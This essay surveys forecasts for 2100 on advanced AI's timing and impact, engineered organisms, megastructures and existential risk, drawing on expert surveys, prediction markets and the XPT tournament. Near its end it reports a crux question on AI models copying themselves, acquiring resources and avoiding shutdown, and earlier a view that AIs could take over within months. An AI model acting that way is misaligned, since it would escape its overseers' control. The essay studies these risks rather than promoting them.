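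For one question in the surveys, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist", meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity "in the long run". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results from 2,704 people.

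| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (example: flourishing grows rapidly) | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (example: humans go extinct) | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%. The median for each row is the middle answer, which usually comes from a different respondent in each row. So the column of medians doesn't describe the views of any typical researcher.

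The median probability for the "extremely good" outcome was 10%, but the mean was 23%. Half of the respondents gave it 10% or less, so the other half must have given it at least 36% on average. A writer can make researchers seem more or less doubtful about an AI utopia by choosing which figure to quote.

Neither number is quite the probability of a utopia, however. The only example of an "extremely good" outcome respondents saw was rapid growth in human flourishing, which is a lower bar than unlimited abundance. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases and end poverty while people stayed in charge could reasonably have called that "extremely good", even though it sounds more like Futurama than Singularia.

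Many researchers took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher.

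The organisers also asked each respondent one of three questions that were more directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question was about AI advances causing such a disaster, 47% gave it a chance of at least 10%. When it was about people's inability to control AI causing it, 51% did, although losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it looks like the conjunction fallacy.

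The median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in the first survey, in 2016, to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. In a 2019 survey that other researchers ran with the same five outcomes, the medians were 20% for "extremely good" and 2% for "extremely bad." *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older poll in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The 2023 means for those two outcomes add up to 27%, so overall pessimism may have changed less than the fall from 20% to 10% suggests.

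All of these answers are now old for such a fast-moving field. The December 2024 survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites this result and adds that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

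### What pollsters ask the public

Polls of the general public usually concern the present. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compares five national polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each pollster worded the question differently.

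These percentages are weak evidence of how people expect AI to turn out, because someone can look forward to an AI utopia and still want more time to prepare for it. AI researchers were divided about the pace of AI progress in 2023. Asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current speed.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to addressing the long run. In September 2026, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and pessimism outweighed optimism, although there was hope for scientific advances. But the share of people who worry about an outcome doesn't measure its probability. If everyone in a country thought there was a 10% chance of disaster, a poll might find all of them worried, or hardly any, depending on how much risk they were used to.

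Surveys of experts can also fail to collect probabilities. In 2022, 36% of a group of computational linguists agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The deadline is close to 2100, but a respondent who thought the chance was 2% and one who thought it was 60% could both have agreed. The public survey that accompanied the XPT collected probabilities, but the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

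### When machines could do everything

The odds for 2100 also depend on when advanced AI arrives. AI Impacts asked survey respondents about timing in two ways. Some gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2047.

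That date combines two quite different estimates. People asked to name years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while people asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The organisers had assigned the two forms at random, so the wording must explain nearly all of the gap. One possible reason is anchoring, since seeing "50 years" on the form may make such a long wait seem reasonable.

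Changing the wording from tasks to occupations had a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance that AI can do every task | 50% chance that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

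The dates for occupations (right) are 69 to 104 years later than those for tasks (left). If an occupation consists of tasks, they shouldn't be later at all, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They mention that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

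The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two dates make no sense together, and that readers should mostly use 2047 and treat 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with similar surveys. That seems too quick, because the occupation question made people think about particular jobs, which could have improved their answers. Adamczewski (2024) instead combines the answers to both questions in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and finds that the earlier dates have received far more publicity.

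People have also explained the gap away by misreading the question. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both cases, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, states that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a good reason for a later date if the survey had asked about adoption.

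The answers about tasks suggest that AI will probably be able to do everything well before 2100, but the answers about occupations suggest that it probably won't be able to by 2100.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent forecasts mostly give dates long before 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus for a general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published even shorter timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually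 all tasks before 2028, which is close to the definition of HLMI.

Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's current rate of AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

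They then tried several ways of projecting the trend. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from AI developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Rerunning their model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if the company's true rate were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

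When some of the same forecasters published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for advanced AI to arrive, but their dates for even odds were later. A forecaster who gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and smaller amounts to each of many later years considers 2027 the most likely year, but still gives a low chance of AI arriving by then. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note to the scenario to keep readers from confusing the most likely year with the even-odds date.

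Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also lists many sceptics. Slower forecasts from early 2026 still fall well before 2100. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that the central estimates for its arrival from prediction markets, and from models based on trends in computing power, fall in the 2030s.

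Whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or the late 2030s matters much more to governments and companies than to someone estimating the state of the world in 2100, since either date leaves at least 60 years for the consequences. A median in the 2030s still leaves a 50% chance of a later date, and we can't work out from the median how much of that chance lies beyond 2100.

### Arrival and outcome

It is easy to confuse a forecast that advanced AI will arrive with a forecast that it will go well or badly. In about October 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the human condition change fundamentally before 2100?*, by the user Jgalt, had a median forecast of 99% from 272 forecasters. Read literally, the title covers a utopia, a permanent dictatorship run by machines and human extinction, so forecasters who gave the same 99% could still disagree completely about whether the change would be good.

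The mean was 86.3%, so the forecasters were less unanimous than the median suggests. At least half must have answered 99% or more, and the other half must have averaged about 73% to bring the mean down that far. Many forecasters may have had moderate doubts, or a few may have had strong ones. If seven out of eight had answered 99% and the eighth had answered 0%, the median and mean would have been nearly the same as those reported.

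The probability of an AI utopia combines both parts:

P(HLMI by 2100 and extremely good) = P(HLMI by 2100) × P(extremely good | HLMI by 2100)

A rough calculation can use the researchers' mean of 23% for the second factor. Their 2023 answers about tasks put the first factor above 50%, so the product is between 11.5% and 23%. Their answers about occupations put the first factor below 50%, so the product is below 11.5%. Someone who accepts the forecasts of 2026 might put the first factor close to 100%, which brings the product close to 23%. A product above 23% would require more optimism about the outcome, however soon the AI arrives.

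The calculation assumes that the date AI arrives doesn't affect the outcome, and many who expect it soonest would disagree. Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher (make it pursue the aims they intend), and they call for a pause. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and also wants a pause. For them, an earlier date raises the first factor but lowers the second, so evidence of faster progress could make a utopia by 2100 less likely.

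The 23% estimate also has no deadline. The median respondent in 2023 gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2090 and its greatest benefits after 2100 could have given "extremely good" a 90% probability without expecting anything like a utopia in 2100.

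## What odds have been put on engineered organisms and megastructures?

It should be easier to recognise a living mammoth or a space elevator than an AI utopia, but lists for 2100 often use broader terms than these. "Engineered organisms" could mean the bacteria that have made insulin for diabetics since the 1980s, or bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody yet knows how to make. "Megastructures", meaning artificial structures on a planetary or larger scale, range from a cable reaching into space to a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

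### Cells built from non-living parts

SpudCell, the University of Minnesota's synthetic cell, is "not alive by any definition" because it can't survive without constant deliveries of food and ribosomes, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026). The ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli* (Youmshajekian, *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, 2026). A ribosome on its own isn't alive, so the university could describe all the cell's components as non-living even though bacteria made some of them.

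Youmshajekian reports that SpudCell may falter after five generations because its ribosomes become too thinly spread. Its genome is also split into several pieces of DNA, and by then only about 30% of the cells have inherited a full set.

Before the announcement, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative had given odds on a stricter event, a self-sustaining cell made entirely from synthesised components by 2035. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* pages show a consensus of 4% in June 2025, just after the question opened, and 12% in January 2026. SpudCell wouldn't count, because its ribosomes come from a natural cell. RAND stopped taking forecasts on the day the university announced SpudCell, so participants couldn't update their odds.

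The main missing step is getting a cell to build its own ribosomes. Each ribosome contains dozens of proteins and several strands of RNA, which have to come together in the right order. In December 2025, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of scientists assembling a ribosome from purely synthetic parts by 2030 at 38%, down from 60% in July. Biologists would still have to get a cell to make ribosomes from its own genes and share them out when it divides.

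Manifold's 27% for a multicellular organism is higher than RAND's 12% for a single cell, but the two questions define "synthetic" differently. Nobody seems to have published careful odds on either kind of organism by 2100.

### Extinct animals

Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, announced in 2025 that it had revived the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (Kluger, 2026) reports that scientists compared DNA from a fossil tooth and ear bone with the grey wolf genome, and made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They then moved the nucleus of an edited cell into a dog's egg, and a domestic dog carried the embryo.

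The rest of the animal's genome is that of a grey wolf. The zoologist Philip Seddon commented in the Science Media Centre's *Company claims to have "de-extincted" the dire wolf* that "Dire Wolf de-extinction is not what it seems." Black (2025) wrote in *Is this really a dire wolf?* that the question was still open. In December 2026 the company announced two more pups, and Takahashi (2026) again called the dire wolf the first de-extincted animal in *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more dire wolves*.

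The accuracy of one old forecast depends on this dispute. Metaculus' *Will a species extinct for > 1000 years be brought back* (2016) had a deadline of 1 May 2026, and forecasters put the chance at 40% when the question closed in 2018. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.36 if the wolves count, since the event then happened a year early, and 0.16 if they don't.

Other forecasts come from two more Metaculus questions, *Will the Tasmanian Tiger be brought back from extinction before 2035?* (2022) and *When will the first baby of an extinct vertebrate species be born*, and from two Manifold markets, *When will an animal get de-extinct for the first time?* and *What will happen during the woolly mammoth de-extinction project by 2050?*

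| Event | Platform | Forecast | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any species extinct for over 1,000 years revived before May 2026 | Metaculus | 40% | 457 |
| Tasmanian tiger revived before 2035 | Metaculus | 18% | 41 |
| First baby of an extinct vertebrate species "born or hatched naturally" | Metaculus | Median 2046 | 18 |
| Any extinct animal revived before 2036 | Manifold | 83% | 79 |
| Living woolly mammoth born by 2050 | Manifold | 33% | 15 |

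The forecast with a median of 2046 dates from the end of 2024, before Colossal announced its wolves. Together, these 18 people gave about a 95% chance that such a birth would happen by 2100.

The mammoth market is less reliable. Its traders gave a 73% chance that Colossal would go out of business without officially cancelling the project, and a 59% chance that it would announce a cancellation. These can't both happen, but the odds add up to 132%.

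Colossal has pushed back its own dates. When the company launched in 2021, its co-founder George Church told National Geographic that the first hybrid calf was six years away even on the most aggressive timeline. The company's target for a birth was 2028, but its chief executive, Ben Lamm, now expects one in the early 2030s: "Not 2036, but not 2030 either." The expected wait was seven years in 2021 and is five to nine years today. Herridge (2021) pointed out in *Before making a mammoth, ask the public* that scientists had been promising a mammoth for about 20 years, usually within the decade.

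One reason for the delay is that the company first expected to edit about 60 elephant genes, and the number is now about 150 and rising. For instance, its scientists still have to work out how to give an elephant the skin glands that kept a mammoth's coat supple. In 2025 they made 38 mice with long, shaggy hair, but they have not yet produced a mammoth embryo or brought an elephant pregnancy to term.

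### Edited embryos

Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. If those births count, a forecast of "designer babies by 2100" came true before most of today's forecasters gave their odds. But the forecast could instead require millions of parents to choose their children's traits.

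Safety is the next obstacle to widespread use. An editing tool can cut the genome in the wrong place, or change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, governments would still have to allow the procedure and parents would have to want it.

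No one has published odds of any quality on how common embryo editing will be in 2100. The closest estimate is Metaculus' 51% for compulsory genetic engineering somewhere. A country that enforced such a rule would have widespread editing, so anyone who accepts that estimate should give at least a 51% chance to editing becoming common somewhere. Few of the forecasters are likely to have worked this through.

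### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative warns that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants.

*Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides on the National Academies' website, states that scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria in 10–30 years (2035–2055). RAND thinks the capability is probably at least a decade away and would take major investment and technical breakthroughs. Both estimates describe when scientists could create mirror bacteria if they tried, not the probability that they will. The slides argue that nobody should try. Kate Adamala, who led the work on SpudCell, is one of the scientists named on the slides.

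SpudCell's borrowed ribosomes wouldn't help build a mirror organism, because natural ribosomes make natural proteins. Researchers would have to build mirror ribosomes from parts that don't exist in any organism. Speakers at a National Academies workshop also suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism that can copy itself.

In January 2026, RAND's forecasters also gave a 45% chance that, by the end of 2030, the US, EU or UK would put mirror biology under the oversight rules for research with both peaceful and harmful uses. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are.

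There seem to be no odds on whether anyone will make mirror bacteria by 2100. Such odds would have to cover both whether it becomes scientifically possible and whether everyone able to do it decides against it for decades. If prevention works, a forecaster who was right about the science could still be wrong about whether the bacteria get made.

### Space elevators

A space elevator would be a cable running from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite orbits once a day and so stays above the same place on Earth. Vehicles would climb the cable instead of using rockets, which is attractive because fuel usually makes up more than 90% of a rocket's mass on the launchpad, according to Scientific American's *Space Elevators Are Less Sci-Fi Than You Think*.

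The obstacle is the weight of the cable. Every part of it has to hold up everything below. Gravity weakens with height, and the Earth's rotation supports some of the weight, but the energy needed to lift one kilogram of cable from the ground to geostationary orbit along the rotating cable is still

Φ = *GM*(1/*R* − 1/*r*) − ½ω²(*r*² − *R*²) ≈ 48 million joules

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre to geostationary orbit, and ω is the Earth's rate of rotation. A cable of constant thickness would need a strength-to-density ratio of Φ. With that ratio, about 4,900 km of cable could hang under its own weight in the gravity at the Earth's surface without breaking.

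Engineers could use a weaker material if they made the cable thicker towards the top. If *s* is the material's ratio of strength to density, the cross-section at geostationary height must be *e*^(Φ/*s*) times the cross-section at the ground. The following rough calculation uses typical strengths and leaves no safety margin.

| Material | Strength ÷ density (million joules per kg) | Length that can hang under its own weight | Cross-section at the top compared with the ground |
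|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steel wire | 0.25 | 26 km | More than 10⁸⁰ times |
| Kevlar | 2.5 | 250 km | About 260 million times |
| Single carbon nanotube | 46 | 4,700 km | About 3 times |

The ratio for steel is at least as large as the number of atoms in the observable universe. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, would be strong enough, but the figure in the table comes from laboratory tests of single nanotubes. No one has yet made them into a cable tens of thousands of kilometres long that keeps most of this strength and can survive lightning, space debris and years of use.

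The Metaculus question *Will a space elevator successfully be built on Earth before 2100?* (AdamKosloff, 2018) has a combined forecast of 9% from 334 forecasters. An earlier Metaculus forecast was also 9%, with the middle half of answers between 2% and 18%. A separate question stood at 3%. It had a deadline of 2046 and also allowed a skyhook, a shorter cable that hangs from orbit without touching the ground.

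The Manifold market *Will Earth have a Space Elevator before 2050?* stood at 10%, higher than Metaculus' figure for a date 50 years later, but only 14 people had traded in it. Related markets stood at 3% for an elevator before 2030 and 2% for one before 2035. These figures are inconsistent, since any elevator built before 2030 is also built before 2035.

Engineers' predicted dates have not held up well either. Brad Edwards, co-author of an influential 2003 book on space elevators, said in about 2012 that one was technologically possible within 10 or 15 years. But he expected it to take much longer in practice and had left the field, according to Scientific American. The Japanese construction company Obayashi planned to build one in 2025 but has reportedly postponed it, according to Science Friday.

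### Settlements off Earth

People have lived in orbit continuously since November 2000, when the first long-term crew reached the International Space Station. Whether that counts as a settlement off Earth depends on how many people a settlement needs and how much help they can get. Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that humanity would maintain a continuous presence off Earth until 2050, but only a 0.1% chance that a settlement on the Moon would last at least a year before 2030.

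The longest-range question is *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018), and its forecast has fallen steeply.

| Date | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 58% | 537 |
| January 2025 | 52% | 562 |
| November 2025 | 40% | 626 |

Some forecasters may have changed their minds in those 14 months about how soon people would go to Mars or whether humans would still be in charge by then, though no physical discovery made space less habitable. Another 89 people also joined, and because the middle half of the answers in Metaculus' January figures ran from 30% to 77%, a modest change in who took part could have moved the median a long way.

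A settlement has to stop depending on deliveries. Each person needs about 0.8 kg of oxygen and 0.6 kg of dry food a day, or roughly half a tonne a year, even if the settlement recycles all its water. For 10,000 people that is about 5,000 tonnes a year, twelve times the mass of the International Space Station. The settlers would need to grow their own food and make their own air, and eventually manufacture spare parts, medicines and electronics. Nobody has kept even a small group alive for years in a sealed system that does all of this. On Mars or the Moon they would also need protection from radiation, and doctors don't know whether children would develop normally in the low gravity there.

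Metaculus' *In what year will the first private citizen become a permanent off-Earth resident* (2025) had a median answer of 2068 from 30 forecasters. That question covers only one resident, and there seem to be no careful odds on a settlement of, say, a million people by 2100.

### Dyson swarms

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 0.3% in November 2025, with 46 forecasters. Forecasters assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived and estimate the chance that construction will have begun five years later.

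So 0.3% is the chance of a Dyson swarm within five years of AGI, not by 2100. If AGI arrived in 2031, the forecast would end in 2036, 64 years before 2100. Someone could consistently give 0.3% to this question and 50% to a swarm by 2100 if they thought AI would need a few decades to prepare. The 0.3% is also compatible with Ren and Khoja's 75%, which concerns only whether a swarm would be feasible.

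No law of physics rules out a swarm, but its size makes a five-year deadline hard to meet. Collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need an area of about 2.8 × 10²¹ square metres, or 5.5 million times the surface of the Earth, to capture 1% of the Sun's output. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh slightly more than the entire asteroid belt. The world now makes very roughly 3 billion square metres of solar panels a year, and at that rate it would take about a trillion years to make enough.

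This is why forecasts of Dyson swarms usually assume that AI will run factories that build more factories. Production would have to double about 40 times before the factories could build a swarm in a year. If it doubled every year, they would reach that capacity in 40 years, well before 2100 if AGI arrived in the 2030s. To reach it within five years of AGI, production would have to double every six or seven weeks. The Metaculus question is much easier to satisfy because it only requires a swarm to be under construction, and a company that launched a few collectors might well announce that it had begun.

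Metaculus users expect much less growth in those five years. In the same series, 28 forecasters gave a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours for humanity's energy consumption five years after AGI, a little over twice today's. A swarm that captured 1% of sunlight would collect about 80 billion times the forecast amount in a year. Nobody seems to have given careful odds on a swarm by 2100 without assuming either AGI or a decision to build one.

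### What the public expects

In 2010, the Pew Research Center asked Americans what they expected by 2050. Of those surveyed, 51% thought scientists would bring back an extinct species by cloning, and 53% thought ordinary people would travel in space. In 2014, Pew asked about the next 50 years, and 81% expected lab-grown organs for transplant patients, but only 33% expected colonies on other planets. Two-thirds thought it would be a change for the worse if parents could alter their children's DNA to make them smarter, healthier or more athletic.

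In a 2023 Pew survey, 55% of Americans expected people to travel to space routinely as tourists within 50 years. This is close to the 2010 figure, although companies had begun flying paying customers in the meantime.

The 33% who expected colonies is a share of respondents, as in the polls about AI, not a probability like the 40% that Metaculus gives to a sustainable presence off Earth. These surveys are mainly useful as a history of popular expectations.

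### Prototypes, physics and AI

Most of the forecasts about organisms start from something that already exists. SpudCell divides, the edited wolves are alive, and He's edited twins have been born. Forecasters can consider how quickly the work has progressed, including delays such as the mammoth's slipping dates, and how much remains. Off-world settlement also has a prototype in the International Space Station, which relies on regular deliveries much as SpudCell does. However, a prototype can be a poor guide if the missing step is much harder than the steps before it.

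Nobody has built a prototype of a space elevator or a mirror bacterium. Engineers can calculate how strong an elevator cable has to be, and chemists expect mirror molecules to react with each other just as their natural counterparts do. This helps establish that both are possible, but a forecaster still has to guess whether anyone will want them, find a way to build them and pay for the work. Cheap reusable rockets could remove much of the reason to build an elevator even if a suitable cable became available.

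The odds of a Dyson swarm depend almost entirely on AI and automated factories. AI could also speed up the other projects by finding a way to spin nanotubes into cable or to assemble ribosomes. The 9% for a space elevator may therefore combine high odds from people who expect AI to solve the problem with low odds from people who expect engineers to have little help. Forecasters moved their expected dates for AI's arrival much earlier in 2026, and most of the odds on organisms and megastructures are older than that.

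Even organised attempts to forecast a century ahead have mostly left these events out. In 2022, Metaculus recruited professional forecasters from the top 2% of its users, alongside a public tournament, to predict measures of human progress as far ahead as 2122. It chose measures with regularly updated data and a single trend line, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome and the number of objects launched into space each year. No space elevator has ever operated, so there is no such trend to extend.

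## Do superforecasters and subject experts agree about 2100?

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the XPT forecast whether humanity would suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2100, and tried to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, typically from university departments, research labs and think tanks. The experts thought both outcomes were much more likely than the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion did not close the gap.

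The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the institute probably swapped the two figures.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages, as Clancy explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). First, everyone forecast alone. Next, superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate teams and forecast again. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams argued and revised their forecasts. Finally, they saw what other teams had predicted and why, and could revise their forecasts once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

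The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for later dates they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for written explanations that were persuasive and helped others forecast better.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, which would be over 800 million people today. Extinction again meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

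| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Many of them could imagine a nuclear war that killed a billion people, but not one that left fewer than 5,000 survivors.

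The two groups disagreed most about AI when measured in percentage points, but in ratios they disagreed nearly as much about nuclear extinction and more about biology. Clancy estimates from the answers on pandemics that the experts' figure for the yearly risk of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters'. People who gave high odds for one danger also tended to give high odds for the others, so AI alone can't explain why the groups disagree.

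### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Several later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of the notes were hasty and hard to read. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

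Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lack of movement may have occurred because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing the evidence methodically. They may have done so more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon. As support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

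The first of these findings is weak evidence. Someone who believed that AI would become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to dismiss, because a person who has weighed both sides should have some idea of what the other side thinks. But it concerns only the worried participants, and the sceptics didn't change their minds either.

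### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

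The two groups estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Someone who could see the future could answer this question, but anyone else would have to wait at least a million years to confirm that a collapse met the definition.

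Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics also read the blog series *Most important century*. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
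| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without taking part. Similar stubbornness appears in other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their scientific opponents, only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

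The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these questions had to resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give to an AI catastrophe if that event happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar AI evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

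### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and examined the middle pair in detail. That pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of AI catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
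| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined these into about 22%. The gap to expect in 2030 is then roughly

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points

This is about one point less than today. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35%, which they round to "about 5%" in their summary.

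If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise much further, widening the gap between their forecasts. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became slightly less worried.

Even that small improvement depends on mixing in Blake's lower odds of finding the abilities. By Yael's own odds, her two possible forecasts average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which is her current forecast. If her odds of finding the abilities are right, the gap will on average stay as wide as it is.

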